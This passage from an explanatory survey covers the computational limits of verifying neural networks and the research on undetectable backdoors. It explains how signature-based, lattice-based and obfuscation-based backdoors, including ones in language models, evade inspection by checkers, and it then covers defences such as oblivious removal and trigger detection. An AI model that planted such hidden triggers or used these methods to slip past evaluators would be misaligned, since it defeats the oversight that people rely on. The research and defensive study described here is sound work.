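The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of on/off patterns, which can reach 2^n in a network with n ReLUs. Safety under any one pattern has a short proof, because when linear inequalities have no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction such as 1 ≤ 0. But a proof for the whole network may need a separate contradiction for each pattern. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, but other restrictions help much less. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is still NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) with a single hidden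 layer, and also when the weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

### What testing can show

A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 binary pixels, so there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible images. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 4 × 10^13 years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

Evaluators usually test a random sample instead. If n random tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. If a fraction p of inputs fail, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n, and lower when p is larger.

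A thousand clean tests therefore limit the failure rate to about 0.3 per cent, whether the network has 100 inputs or a million. But some failures may still exist. A billion clean tests limit the rate to three in a billion, which still allows almost 4 × 10^21 bad images out of 2^100. If only one image is bad, random testing needs about 3 × 2^100 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, three times as many as testing every image once would take.

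A small network in Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, shows how tests can mislead. It takes two numbers, x and y, and has three ReLUs:

- p = max(0, 0.33x + 0.2y)
- q = max(0, 1.13y − 0.1x)
- r = max(0, 1.03x − 1.03y)

The network's output is 0.24p + 0.84q + 0.97r + 0.07. Bollig notes that it is unclear what the network computes, and lists three results: 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to return roughly the larger number, but for 100 and 0 it gives 107.9. This happens because q switches off when y is less than about an eleventh of x, and the other two units then add up to too much.

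If x and y range from 0 to 100, the output is off by more than 1 for about 3 per cent of inputs. Three random tests would miss all of these inputs about nine times in ten, but a hundred would find at least one about 96 per cent of the time, so random testing works well on a flaw this common.

The 3/n rule also assumes that inputs in real use come from the same source as the test inputs, so it does not hold if someone searches for a bad input and uses it repeatedly.

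### Alignment as an absence claim

Several researchers have applied these results to AI alignment. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proves that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, is perfectly safe. Yao builds a policy from a logical formula so that the policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true under every setting of its variables.

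Yao extends the result to evaluators who tolerate a small error rate, if their tolerance is below the smallest error rate an imperfect policy can have. This barely extends the result, because such an evaluator still has to insist on perfection. For example, if each input consists of 100 binary values and all combinations are equally likely, a single bad input gives an error rate of 2^−100, and the tolerance must be smaller than that. The problem becomes far easier with a realistic tolerance. A few thousand random tests can usually distinguish an error rate below 1 per cent from one above 2 per cent, no matter how many possible inputs there are.

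Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, describes related results by Agarwal (2026) about alignment properties that some systems have and others lack. According to Großmann, Agarwal shows that deciding whether a system has such a property on all its inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which pass numbers through their layers once, and undecidable for systems that can do everything a Turing machine can, and that finitely many observations can't in general certify the property if inputs can be any length. The hardness and undecidability results match those for ReLU networks and for programs in general. Großmann uses them to argue that alignment can't be guaranteed in open-ended use, but grants that they concern the worst case and don't make every system or property hard to verify.

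Fixing the system in advance doesn't always remove the difficulty. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that deciding safety can be PSPACE-complete for one particular agent, even with trivial tools and hard constraints. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains both NP and coNP. The agent is fixed, but the rest of the problem varies from case to case, so this is not a single yes-or-no question. The paper's title is too strong, because this is also a worst-case result.

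### Longer inputs and repeated runs

A *transformer* is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It reads text as a sequence of symbols and uses attention, which lets the calculation at each position use information from other positions. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified type in which each position uses information from only one other, the one with the highest score. Ties go to the leftmost or the rightmost position. Actual language models blend information from many positions at once.

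Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given transformer accepts at least one text, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete. If accepting a text counts as misbehaviour, this is the problem of deciding whether a bad input exists. It is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with exponentially much memory, even if the transformer calculates only with whole numbers of a fixed number of bits. No polynomial-time method can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem, which is a proven result, whereas for NP-complete problems it is only a conjecture.

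The proof uses texts divided into blocks that are numbered in binary (0000, 0001, 0010 and so on). At each block, attention finds the previous block, and the transformer checks that the number has gone up by one. With N-digit numbers, a small transformer can therefore accept only texts that count through all 2^N numbers. Attention can also find the most recent block with the same number, so the transformer can compare each row of a table with the row above. The text can then record a complete run of a Turing machine in a table like the one in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem, with 2^N squares of tape in each row.

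Such a run can take 2^(2^N) steps, and the shortest accepted text is then at least that long. For N = 8, this is 2^256, or about 10^77 symbols. The claim that no bad input exists would then be false, but nobody could write down the counterexample. Such a claim is easy to refute only if some bad input is reasonably short.

The result therefore depends on unlimited input. If a language model accepts at most a million symbols, no bad input can be longer than that, and an evaluator can check any proposed bad input by running the model. With such a limit, the safety question is again in coNP.

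Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, obtain a range of results by varying how many times a network runs. They study ReLU networks with at most four units in each layer, which turn four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones. The network then runs again on its own output, much as a network that steers a machine acts repeatedly. They ask whether any starting point in a given region ever leads to a forbidden region.

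For a single run, this is NP-complete, so making networks narrow doesn't make them easy to verify. It is also NP-complete for up to T runs if T is written in tally marks, which make the problem's description longer as T grows. If T is written in binary, a short description can allow an enormous number of runs, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. With no limit on the number of runs, it is undecidable.

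The proof stores a Turing machine's tape in the digits of a number. Most starting points don't represent any tape, which is the same difficulty the input ½ caused for the formulas. Bournez and colleagues use the fourth number as a flag that rises above 0 when the simulation reads an invalid digit and stays above 0 from then on. The undecidability requires exact arithmetic with fractions of any length, so it doesn't apply to real computers, which have finite memory.

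### What verification tools prove in practice

Katz and colleagues put their hardness proof in an appendix to a paper about Reluplex, a verification tool that works. They applied it to 45 networks from a prototype system for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10^90 patterns of on and off. Reluplex still proved several properties, including that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

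Most of those patterns need no separate check. Suppose that x and y in Bollig's network both lie between 40 and 60 and its maker claims the output never exceeds 82. A few multiplications show that in this range p is at most 31.8, q at most 63.8 and r at most 20.6. The output is therefore at most 81.3, which proves the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

This calculation is too crude to prove a limit of 70, because it allows p, q and r to reach their maximums together. A tool can then split the problem into two cases, depending only on whether r is on, because p and q stay on throughout the range. If r is off, the output is at most 61.3. If r is on, the output simplifies to 0.9943x − 0.0019y + 0.07, which is at most 59.7.

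The best current tools calculate bounds, then split cases when the bounds are too loose. They do well when most ReLUs stay on or off over the whole range of inputs, or make little difference to the result. The eight-bracket network is much harder for them because its inputs range from 0 to 1, and simple bounds allow every bracket to reach 1, so they can't exclude the forbidden 8. If P and NP differ, any general method must do a great deal of work on some networks, but a network trained to steer an aircraft need not be one of them.

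An annual competition measures the tools' progress. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track. It proved that no bad input exists in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in each of the other 1,182. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one and gets nothing for returning no verdict, which discourages guessing.

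The organisers usually have to score answers without knowing the right ones in advance. When a tool reports a counterexample, they run the network on it to check it. When a tool reports that no bad input exists, they have no comparable check, and an error may come to light only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, but 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. A long-term goal for the competition is to require tools to supply a proof whenever they report that no bad input exists. These proofs could be very long, but software could check them without relying on the tool that produced them.

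Even a counterexample can be ambiguous. Many tools' proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, so an input very close to the boundary may be bad in theory but harmless on a particular machine. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another tool's "counterexample" to it also counted as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the original conditions exactly. A counterexample can count against a tool that claimed a proof only if it also meets the output conditions exactly.

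Some of the problems remain unsolved. One set contains 60 problems from six image classifiers, including 18 chosen because a leading tool had failed to solve them in 1,000 seconds. A typical claim in this set is that changing each pixel of one particular image by up to 2/255 of the brightness range never alters the image's label. A proof covers only changes of that size to that image, and doesn't show that the original label was right.

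Bollig explains that tools verify such modest claims because a small change to an image is easy to define, whereas it is extremely hard to define mathematically which images show a dog. Anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Similarly, an evaluator may want to know that no prompt makes a language model produce dangerous advice, but the tool would need a precise definition of dangerous advice, and the evaluator has none. Bergsträßer and colleagues add that transformers still mostly cannot be verified in practice, despite the progress with simpler networks.

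Developers can make verification easier by training networks so that simple bounds are tight, though this usually makes the networks less accurate. The six image classifiers were trained this way. An evaluator can insist on such networks, just as Christiano would send back a program that he couldn't follow. But a developer who wants to hide a bad input can build a network around a problem chosen to be hard, such as one that cryptographers use to protect secrets.

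## A trained model that may hold an undetectable backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into classes. This one sorts loan applications into "approve" and "reject". It is as accurate as the bank wanted, but Snoogle can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle then sells customers advice on what to change. The example introduces the paper's proofs that even a careful bank may be unable to find such a flaw.

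A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a program or model, and a *trigger* is an input that sets it off. Snoogle has a secret *key* that lets it turn any application into a trigger. The bank has no key and wants to know whether the classifier has a backdoor.

### Two ways of making a model

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by comparing two training methods. The honest method returns a classifier, and the dishonest one returns a classifier and a key. Each can produce many different classifiers because it makes random choices, such as the weights a network starts with. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can tell which method produced a classifier with much better odds than a coin toss. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the classifier, so a backdoor can count as undetectable even if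 a test that is too slow to run would find it.

How hard a backdoor is to detect also depends on what the checker can see. A *black-box* checker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A *white-box* checker also has the model's full description, including every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because a white-box checker can run every test that a black-box checker can.

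The proofs work like the one about file deletion, but they replace the halting problem with problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. An efficient test for the backdoor would provide an efficient way to solve one of these problems. Nobody has proved that the problems are intractable, and none of them would be if P equalled NP. But many people have tried and failed to solve them efficiently, since encryption and electronic signatures depend on their difficulty.

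### Backdoors hidden from black-box checkers

A digital signature is a string of digits that the owner of a secret key can attach to a message. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but forging a signature for a new message is intractable without the secret key. In Goldwasser and colleagues' first result, the backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding even one such input without the secret key would require forging a signature, so no efficient method can do it.

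This works for any classifier and requires only that secure signatures exist. Even customers who have bought many triggers from Snoogle can't make a new one.

White-box checkers have an advantage because they can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues don't hide the part of the network that checks signatures, so these checkers may notice it, though they still can't find a trigger. The experts who examined Dual_EC_DRBG were in much the same position. A cautious evaluator can reject the model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work on language models by Draguns and colleagues. No efficient attacker can trigger those backdoors without the key, even with access to the weights, but the backdoors are not fully undetectable to someone with that access.

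### Backdoors hidden from white-box checkers

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove white-box undetectability, but only for two simple types of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. In the first, which uses *random Fourier features*, each hidden unit outputs the cosine of a weighted sum, and training adjusts only how the network combines these outputs.

The proof for this type assumes that no efficient method can solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The problem is to tell which of two clouds a set of points came from, in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In the first cloud, the points follow a bell curve in every direction. The second cloud looks the same in almost every direction, but along one secret direction its points bunch into evenly spaced layers. Anyone who knew that direction would see the layers at once. Nobody knows an efficient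 method that works without it, and Joan Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that such a method would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The newest encryption standards rely on those problems being hard.

A network's random weights are like points from the first cloud if it has no backdoor, and like points from the second if it does. An efficient test for the backdoor would therefore also tell the clouds apart efficiently.

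For the second type, a network of ReLUs, the proof assumes that Sparse PCA is intractable. (PCA, or principal component analysis, looks for the directions in which data vary most.) The problem is again to tell the two clouds apart, but here the second cloud is slightly wider along a secret direction that involves only a few of the coordinates. Eggen and colleagues point out that this guarantee is weaker than cryptographers usually want. An efficient test's advantage over guessing shrinks to zero as the network grows, but it may shrink slowly. Cryptographers usually require the advantage to eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n, where n is the size of the problem.

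In both cases, Snoogle can run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A bank that checked every training step but not the source of the random numbers would find nothing wrong. Leike's example of training code with a manipulated source of random numbers relies on the same weakness.

In the random Fourier features version, a trigger is the original input plus the key. A Snoogle customer can therefore recover the key by subtracting the original application from the changed one, and use it to start a rival business.

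Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This conclusion is too broad for white-box checkers, because the proofs that apply to them cover only these two types of network, and few people would choose either for serious work today.

### Accuracy and robustness

The bank will probably test the classifier on past applications that Snoogle never saw. It follows from the definition of undetectability that a backdoored classifier will pass if an honest one would. Measuring accuracy on a sample is efficient, so if backdoored classifiers scored noticeably worse than honest ones, the measurement would detect the backdoor. Triggers must therefore be extremely rare among ordinary applications, and random testing will almost never find them.

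The bank could instead ask for a guarantee of robustness. An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change that makes the classifier give a wrong output. A classifier is *robust* if it has no adversarial examples for changes up to some size. Most classifiers have adversarial examples even without a planted backdoor, but researchers have developed training methods that reduce them.

Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and somebody has an undetectable backdoor for it. The backdoored version of the method produces classifiers in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish these from the robust ones. So an efficient certifier that approves 90 per cent of the robust classifiers will also approve about 90 per cent of the backdoored ones. A correct and efficient verification tool would never approve a backdoored classifier,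 so it would have to return no verdict on almost every classifier, robust or backdoored. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this applies to any robust training method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

However, the argument needs an undetectable backdoor for the training method in question. For arbitrary networks, Goldwasser and colleagues provide only a black-box backdoor, which rules out certifiers that rely on queries. Tools like Reluplex and α,β-CROWN read the weights, so that result doesn't rule out a tool like these that certifies most of the robust networks and none of the backdoored ones.

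### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor is of little use if outsiders can find equally good adversarial examples without the key, because Snoogle then has nothing to sell. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) measure how much the key helps, using a quantity they call *backdoor strength*.

They define it for a different kind of adversarial example. Two different inputs *collide* if the model gives them almost the same output, even though the inputs are far enough apart that their outputs should differ more. The key gives every input a colliding partner. The strength of the backdoor is the ratio of two gaps between outputs:

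- above the line, the smallest gap that any efficient method can produce without the key;
- below the line, the largest gap between any input and the partner that the key gives it.

For example, if outsiders can't get the gap below 0.01 and the key always brings it down to 0.0001 or less, the strength is 100. If the strength is 1 or less, the key does no better than outsiders can without it.

Bogdanov and colleagues report that the 2022 lattice-based backdoor for random Fourier features has a strength below one. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that an outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than someone using the key can. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their triggers need much smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples, but they hadn't analysed how well an outsider could do.

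So honestly trained networks of the same type also have the weakness. If the outsider's attack worked on backdoored networks but not on honest ones, running it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no such test exists if CLWE is intractable. The argument about robustness therefore has little force for these networks, because it assumes a training method that produces robust networks when followed honestly.

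### Collisions in honest networks

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their own backdoor is much stronger, for networks that meet three conditions. First, the first layer has far fewer units than the network has inputs, and its weights are drawn at random from a bell curve and stay fixed during training. Such layers are useful in practice because they shorten the data while roughly preserving the distances between inputs. Second, the remaining layers can stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits. Ordinary ReLUs break this condition because they turn every negative sum into 0. "Leaky" ReLUs satisfy it because they instead multiply negative sums by a small factor, such as 0.01. Third, the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values from 0 to 255 in an image.

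Under the second condition, a close collision must already arise in the first layer. If someone raises one group of inputs by 1 and lowers the rest by 1, the weighted sum in each first-layer unit changes by the total of the first group's weights minus the total of the second group's. When the two totals are nearly equal, the sum hardly changes. The key is a split of the inputs into two groups for which this happens in every unit at once.

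A random layer has such splits by chance. There are 2^n ways to split n inputs, and for a single unit the best split leaves a difference of roughly 2^−n, ignoring less important factors. With m units, the same split has to work for all of them, so the best difference is only about 2^(−n/m). Finding a split anywhere near that good is intractable if the usual assumptions about lattices hold. This difficulty depends on the inputs changing by whole numbers. If they could change by arbitrary fractions, anyone could find a perfect collision by solving m linear equations in n unknowns.

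A trainer who generates the key and the weights together knows one of these splits without searching for it. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the resulting backdoor has strength at least on the order of 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by a factor for how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. They also prove that the *total variation distance* between honest and backdoored networks is on the order of √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors.

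The total variation distance between two random processes is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether an evaluator receives an honest or a backdoored network. If the distance between the processes that produce the two networks is t, the evaluator can guess correctly which one it received with probability at most ½ + t/2, no matter how much computing power it has. Bogdanov and colleagues call this *statistical* undetectability. It is stronger than the 2022 guarantee, which covers only efficient tests.

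With 10,000 inputs and 100 first-layer units, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance is about 0.1, so the best possible guess is right about 55 per cent of the time. The factor 2^(n/m) is 2^100, or about 10^30, and dividing it by √(nm) gives a strength of about 10^27. Ten layers of leaky ReLUs with a factor of 0.01 could reduce this by a factor of up to 10^20, which would still leave a strength of about ten million.

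The distance can't be much smaller than the bound, because a simple test does nearly as well as the bound allows. The test adds up the squares of the first-layer weights. In this example, with a million weights, the total averages 1,000,000 for honestly trained networks and about 999,900 for backdoored ones. But it varies randomly by around 1,400 from one network to the next, so a guess based on it is right only about 51 per cent of the time. An evaluator who received a few thousand networks from the same trainer, all backdoored, could notice that the average was too low.

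The key also gives less control than Snoogle had. It lets the trainer hide one pattern of changes from the model, but not choose the model's output. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger forms of control are possible. Their conditions also exclude most classifiers, including the bank's, because a classifier has to end by reducing its data to a few classes, and a layer that does this breaks the second condition.

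### Who holds the key

Whether the invoice program has hidden behaviour is a fact about the program, because either some input makes it delete files or none does. In the white-box results of 2022, whether a network is backdoored is also a fact about its weights, at least if it has enough hidden units. An evaluator with unlimited computing power could search every possible direction for the layers, and would find them only in a backdoored network.

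With the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, an evaluator with unlimited computing power could search through every split, find the ones that produce collisions, and learn that the network has a weakness. But the same search would succeed on nearly every honest network too. A backdoored network differs in that someone already knows one of those splits. If one company drew its weights at random and another generated its weights together with a key, the two could even deliver identical networks, and nothing in the networks could justify approving one and rejecting the other.

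So "backdoored" here describes a model's history, which leaves almost no trace in its weights. Similarly, Cook's 2000-digit number is the product of the same two primes whether or not anybody remembers them. Certifying robustness also fails for a different reason than before, since a certificate that no collisions exist would be false for honestly trained networks too.

If someone claims that nobody holds a key to a particular model, a holder can disprove the claim by producing the key. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use this to prove that a model is theirs. The trainer publishes the key, and anyone can run the model on two inputs, one all zeros and the other the key itself, and see that the outputs are almost the same. Since nobody else could have found the key, this is good evidence of who made the model. Instead of publishing the key, the trainer could use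 a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that the trainer has a key without revealing it.

Trainers have no similar way to show from the weights alone that they don't hold a key. They would need evidence about how they made the model, such as where its random numbers came from.

### From proofs to working models

Bogdanov and colleagues tried their backdoor on a small network that turns pictures of clothes into lists of numbers, so that similar clothes get similar lists. A simple classifier using these lists was right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. The backdoored pictures produced much closer lists than other pictures of the same kind of garment did. But the network had 784 inputs and 256 first-layer units, which is too little compression for the theorem to be of much use. With these numbers, √(m/n) is 0.57, and 2^(n/m)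 is only about 8, while its divisor, √(nm), is 448. They present the network as a proof of concept and leave its exact total variation distance to future work.

In another experiment, on single layers with 100 inputs, Bogdanov and colleagues compared a planted key with the results of three search algorithms. The key produced gaps of about 2 or 3 × 10^−10, while the smallest gaps the algorithms found were between 0.03 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. A random layer of that size would have no split nearly this good by chance, so an evaluator with unlimited computing power could find the key and conclude that somebody had planted it. They acknowledge that such strong backdoors are no longer statistically undetectable, but think it plausible that no efficient test can find them.

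In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the 2022 backdoor with two free Python libraries for scientific computing. They compared the weights and behaviour of backdoored and clean models and found no evidence of a detectable difference. Their work shows that the backdoor is practical to plant, but it is weak evidence that nobody could detect it. Standard statistical tests are much less powerful than the best attacks on lattices, and they didn't try to reproduce the part of the undetectability argument that relates detection to lattice problems.

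Two other groups extended the Sparse PCA approach to modern image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from a classifier already trained by someone else. Proving undetectability requires comparing the distributions of honest and backdoored models, but nobody knows what distribution the weights of an honestly trained classifier follow. They therefore add random noise to the clean classifier's weights and use the result as the honest model. They prove that telling the backdoored classifier from this noisy one is as hard as Sparse PCA.

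Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the noisy classifier. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that the noise almost never changes the classifier's answers, so any sound detector has to treat the noisy version as clean. This is reasonable if a detector judges only behaviour. But an evaluator can also reject a model because its weights contain unexplained noise, and the proof doesn't show that such an evaluator would miss the noise.

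Choudhary and colleagues tested three types of network on three sets of images. The triggers worked between 93.5 and 99.6 per cent of the time on average on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On a set of traffic signs they worked between 61 and 75 per cent of the time, with large differences between runs. Three existing detectors could barely distinguish backdoored models from clean models with added noise. The shares they flagged in each group differed by 0.12 on average, where a perfect detector would score 1. But the backdoor lowered the accuracy of one type of network, ResNet-18, from 86.8 to 78.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, while the noise alone barely changed it. An evaluator who knew how well the clean version performed could often detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy.

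This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that an efficient test's advantage shrinks to zero as the layers get wider. But it does show that we can conclude little from that guarantee about ResNet-18 at its actual size. The backdoor was much harder to notice in a Vision Transformer (an image classifier built like a language model), where accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 97.5 to 97.3 per cent.

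Eggen and colleagues also plant backdoors in a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, and report high success rates with very little loss of accuracy. They argue that any network that can tell two classes apart must already have a direction in its internal calculations that separates them. An attacker can strengthen this direction instead of adding a new one, then look for a small change to an image that makes the network assign it to the other class. Similarly, the weakness in Bogdanov and colleagues' networks exists before anyone exploits it. But strengthening the direction changes the weights, and Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that nobody can detect the change in practice.

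*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general white-box result, and the only one of these that extends to language models. It relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The paper proves that a trainer can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in any neural network if honest trainers also obfuscate their networks before releasing them. Unlike with the white-box backdoors of 2022, seeing some triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones.

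A language model's input is text, so the trainer can't hide a trigger in the last digits of a number. Kalavasis and colleagues instead assume a method for hiding a message in ordinary-looking writing. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use. A company might have honest reasons to obfuscate a model, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. But developers don't release obfuscated language models today, so an evaluator could refuse one just because it is obfuscated.

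## Defences against a backdoor that cannot be detected

A bank that can't tell whether its classifier has a backdoor may still be able to stop the backdoor from working. The 2022 proofs concern whether the bank can detect a backdoor by inspecting the model. They leave open whether the bank can correct the model's answers or examine each loan application as it arrives.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

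*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The paper compares this to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan worked on both this paper and the 2022 proofs.

Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers below some limit n, starting again from 0 when it reaches n. It gives a wrong answer on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and calls the program three times:

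1. Add u to x.
2. Subtract u from y.
3. Add the two results.

The two u's cancel, so the final result is x + y if all three answers are right. For example, if n is 1,000,000, x is 27, y is 45 and u is 600,000, the three answers are 600,027, 400,045 and 72.

Since u is random, each call has about a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is at most about 45 per cent. So at least about 55 per cent of runs give the right sum. Without knowing where the program's errors are, the user can repeat the procedure with a new u each time and take the most common answer. With 1,001 runs, that answer is wrong less than one time in a thousand, even if all the wrong runs give the same sum.

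This works only because the errors are scattered. A dishonest programmer could make the program add 1 too many whenever the first number is 27. That affects about one input in a million, but the first call always has 27 as its first number, so every run gives 73 and the vote doesn't help. A defence against a backdoor has to make each query, on its own, look like an ordinary random input. The attacker then can't target the queries without making the model inaccurate in general.

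### Which tasks allow removal

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for three kinds of *true function*, meaning the rule that gives the correct answer for each input.

The simplest case is a function that is close to linear, so that the correct output is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose an attacker has corrupted the model's output on one input and on everything similar to it. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input, runs the model on them, and extrapolates from the two outputs. If the model gives 21 at a distance of 10 from the suspicious input and 41 at a distance of 20, the output at the suspicious input should be 1. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median, so a few corrupted points have little effect on the result.

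The hard part is choosing the two points on the line so that each, on its own, is equally likely to be anywhere in the space of inputs. The paper's main technical lemma gives a way to do this. Picking them evenly along the line would put them near the centre far too often, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. An older defence, randomised smoothing, queries only points near the suspicious input, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood with no noticeable loss of accuracy.

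Extending a line over a long distance magnifies small errors. With n inputs, the error can grow by a factor proportional to n. A refined version of the defence does slightly better if the noise in the true labels is harmless, and it also prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down. If the true function is close to a polynomial of degree d, the defender needs d + 1 points on each line, and the error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d. For 100 inputs and degree 2, this factor is 160,000, ignoring constants.

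The third kind of function takes inputs that are all either 1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of *parities*, which are products of some of the inputs, such as the first times the fourth times the seventh. The function is *Fourier-heavy* if none of its non-zero weights is small. Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions, and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

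An accurate model of a Fourier-heavy function has to give noticeable weight to the same parities as the function does, because leaving one out would make it inaccurate. The defender finds these parities by querying the model, then discards it and builds a new one, estimating the weights from their own labelled data. The attacker contributed only the list of parities, and any sufficiently accurate model would have led to the same list.

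For all three kinds, removal counts as secure if the defender gets essentially the same answers whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. Snoogle can choose from a vast number of accurate classifiers, and planting a backdoor means choosing one maliciously. Because secure removal makes the choice irrelevant, it works equally well against undetectable backdoors and weaknesses that nobody planted.

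The guarantee depends on the true function, which the attacker doesn't control. It doesn't depend on how Snoogle built the classifier, as long as the classifier is accurate, and the bank can measure accuracy on a random sample of labelled applications. It is harder for the bank to check whether the correct loan decisions follow a nearly linear or Fourier-heavy rule, and if they don't, the guarantee doesn't hold.

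Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If coin tosses determined the correct label of every input, a defender could learn nothing from the labels of other inputs that would help repair a corrupted answer. Goldwasser and colleagues also use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no method that only queries the model can beat training a new one from scratch for every possible task. The bank can always get rid of Snoogle's backdoor by training from scratch, but it would then have no need for Snoogle's model.

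The conditions also differ greatly from ordinary practice. All three results assume that every possible input is equally likely, which isn't true of loan applications. The accuracy requirement can also be extreme. If the true function is a decision tree of depth five, the proof for Fourier-heavy functions allows the supplied model only one error in about 37,000 inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence, and leave open whether backdoors can be removed for broader families of real tasks.

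### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender can run the model without repairing it and try to recognise inputs that trigger the backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models are classifiers that output 0 or 1, and both players know the class they come from.

1. The attacker chooses how the inputs are distributed and picks an honest classifier f from the class.
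2. A random draw from that distribution provides the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored classifier f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the full description of the classifier and has to say which pair it is.

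In terms of the bank, Snoogle first settles on an honest classifier and only then learns which customer will pay for approval.

The order matters, because an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could make the two cases look identical. For example, if every classifier in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all the others, the attacker could pick an f that outputs 1 only on the trigger, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whatever the coin toss, the defender would almost always see a classifier that outputs 1 only on a random input, and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so they could only guess which case they were in.

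If the trigger comes second, f almost certainly outputs 0 on it, so f* has to output 1. The defender then wins nearly every time by rejecting any input that gives a 1.

The success of a defender with unlimited computing power depends on the class's *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. For example, classifiers that approve all loans below some limit and reject the rest have a VC dimension of 1. For any one loan, some of these classifiers approve it and others reject it, but none approves a larger loan while rejecting a smaller one.

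Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

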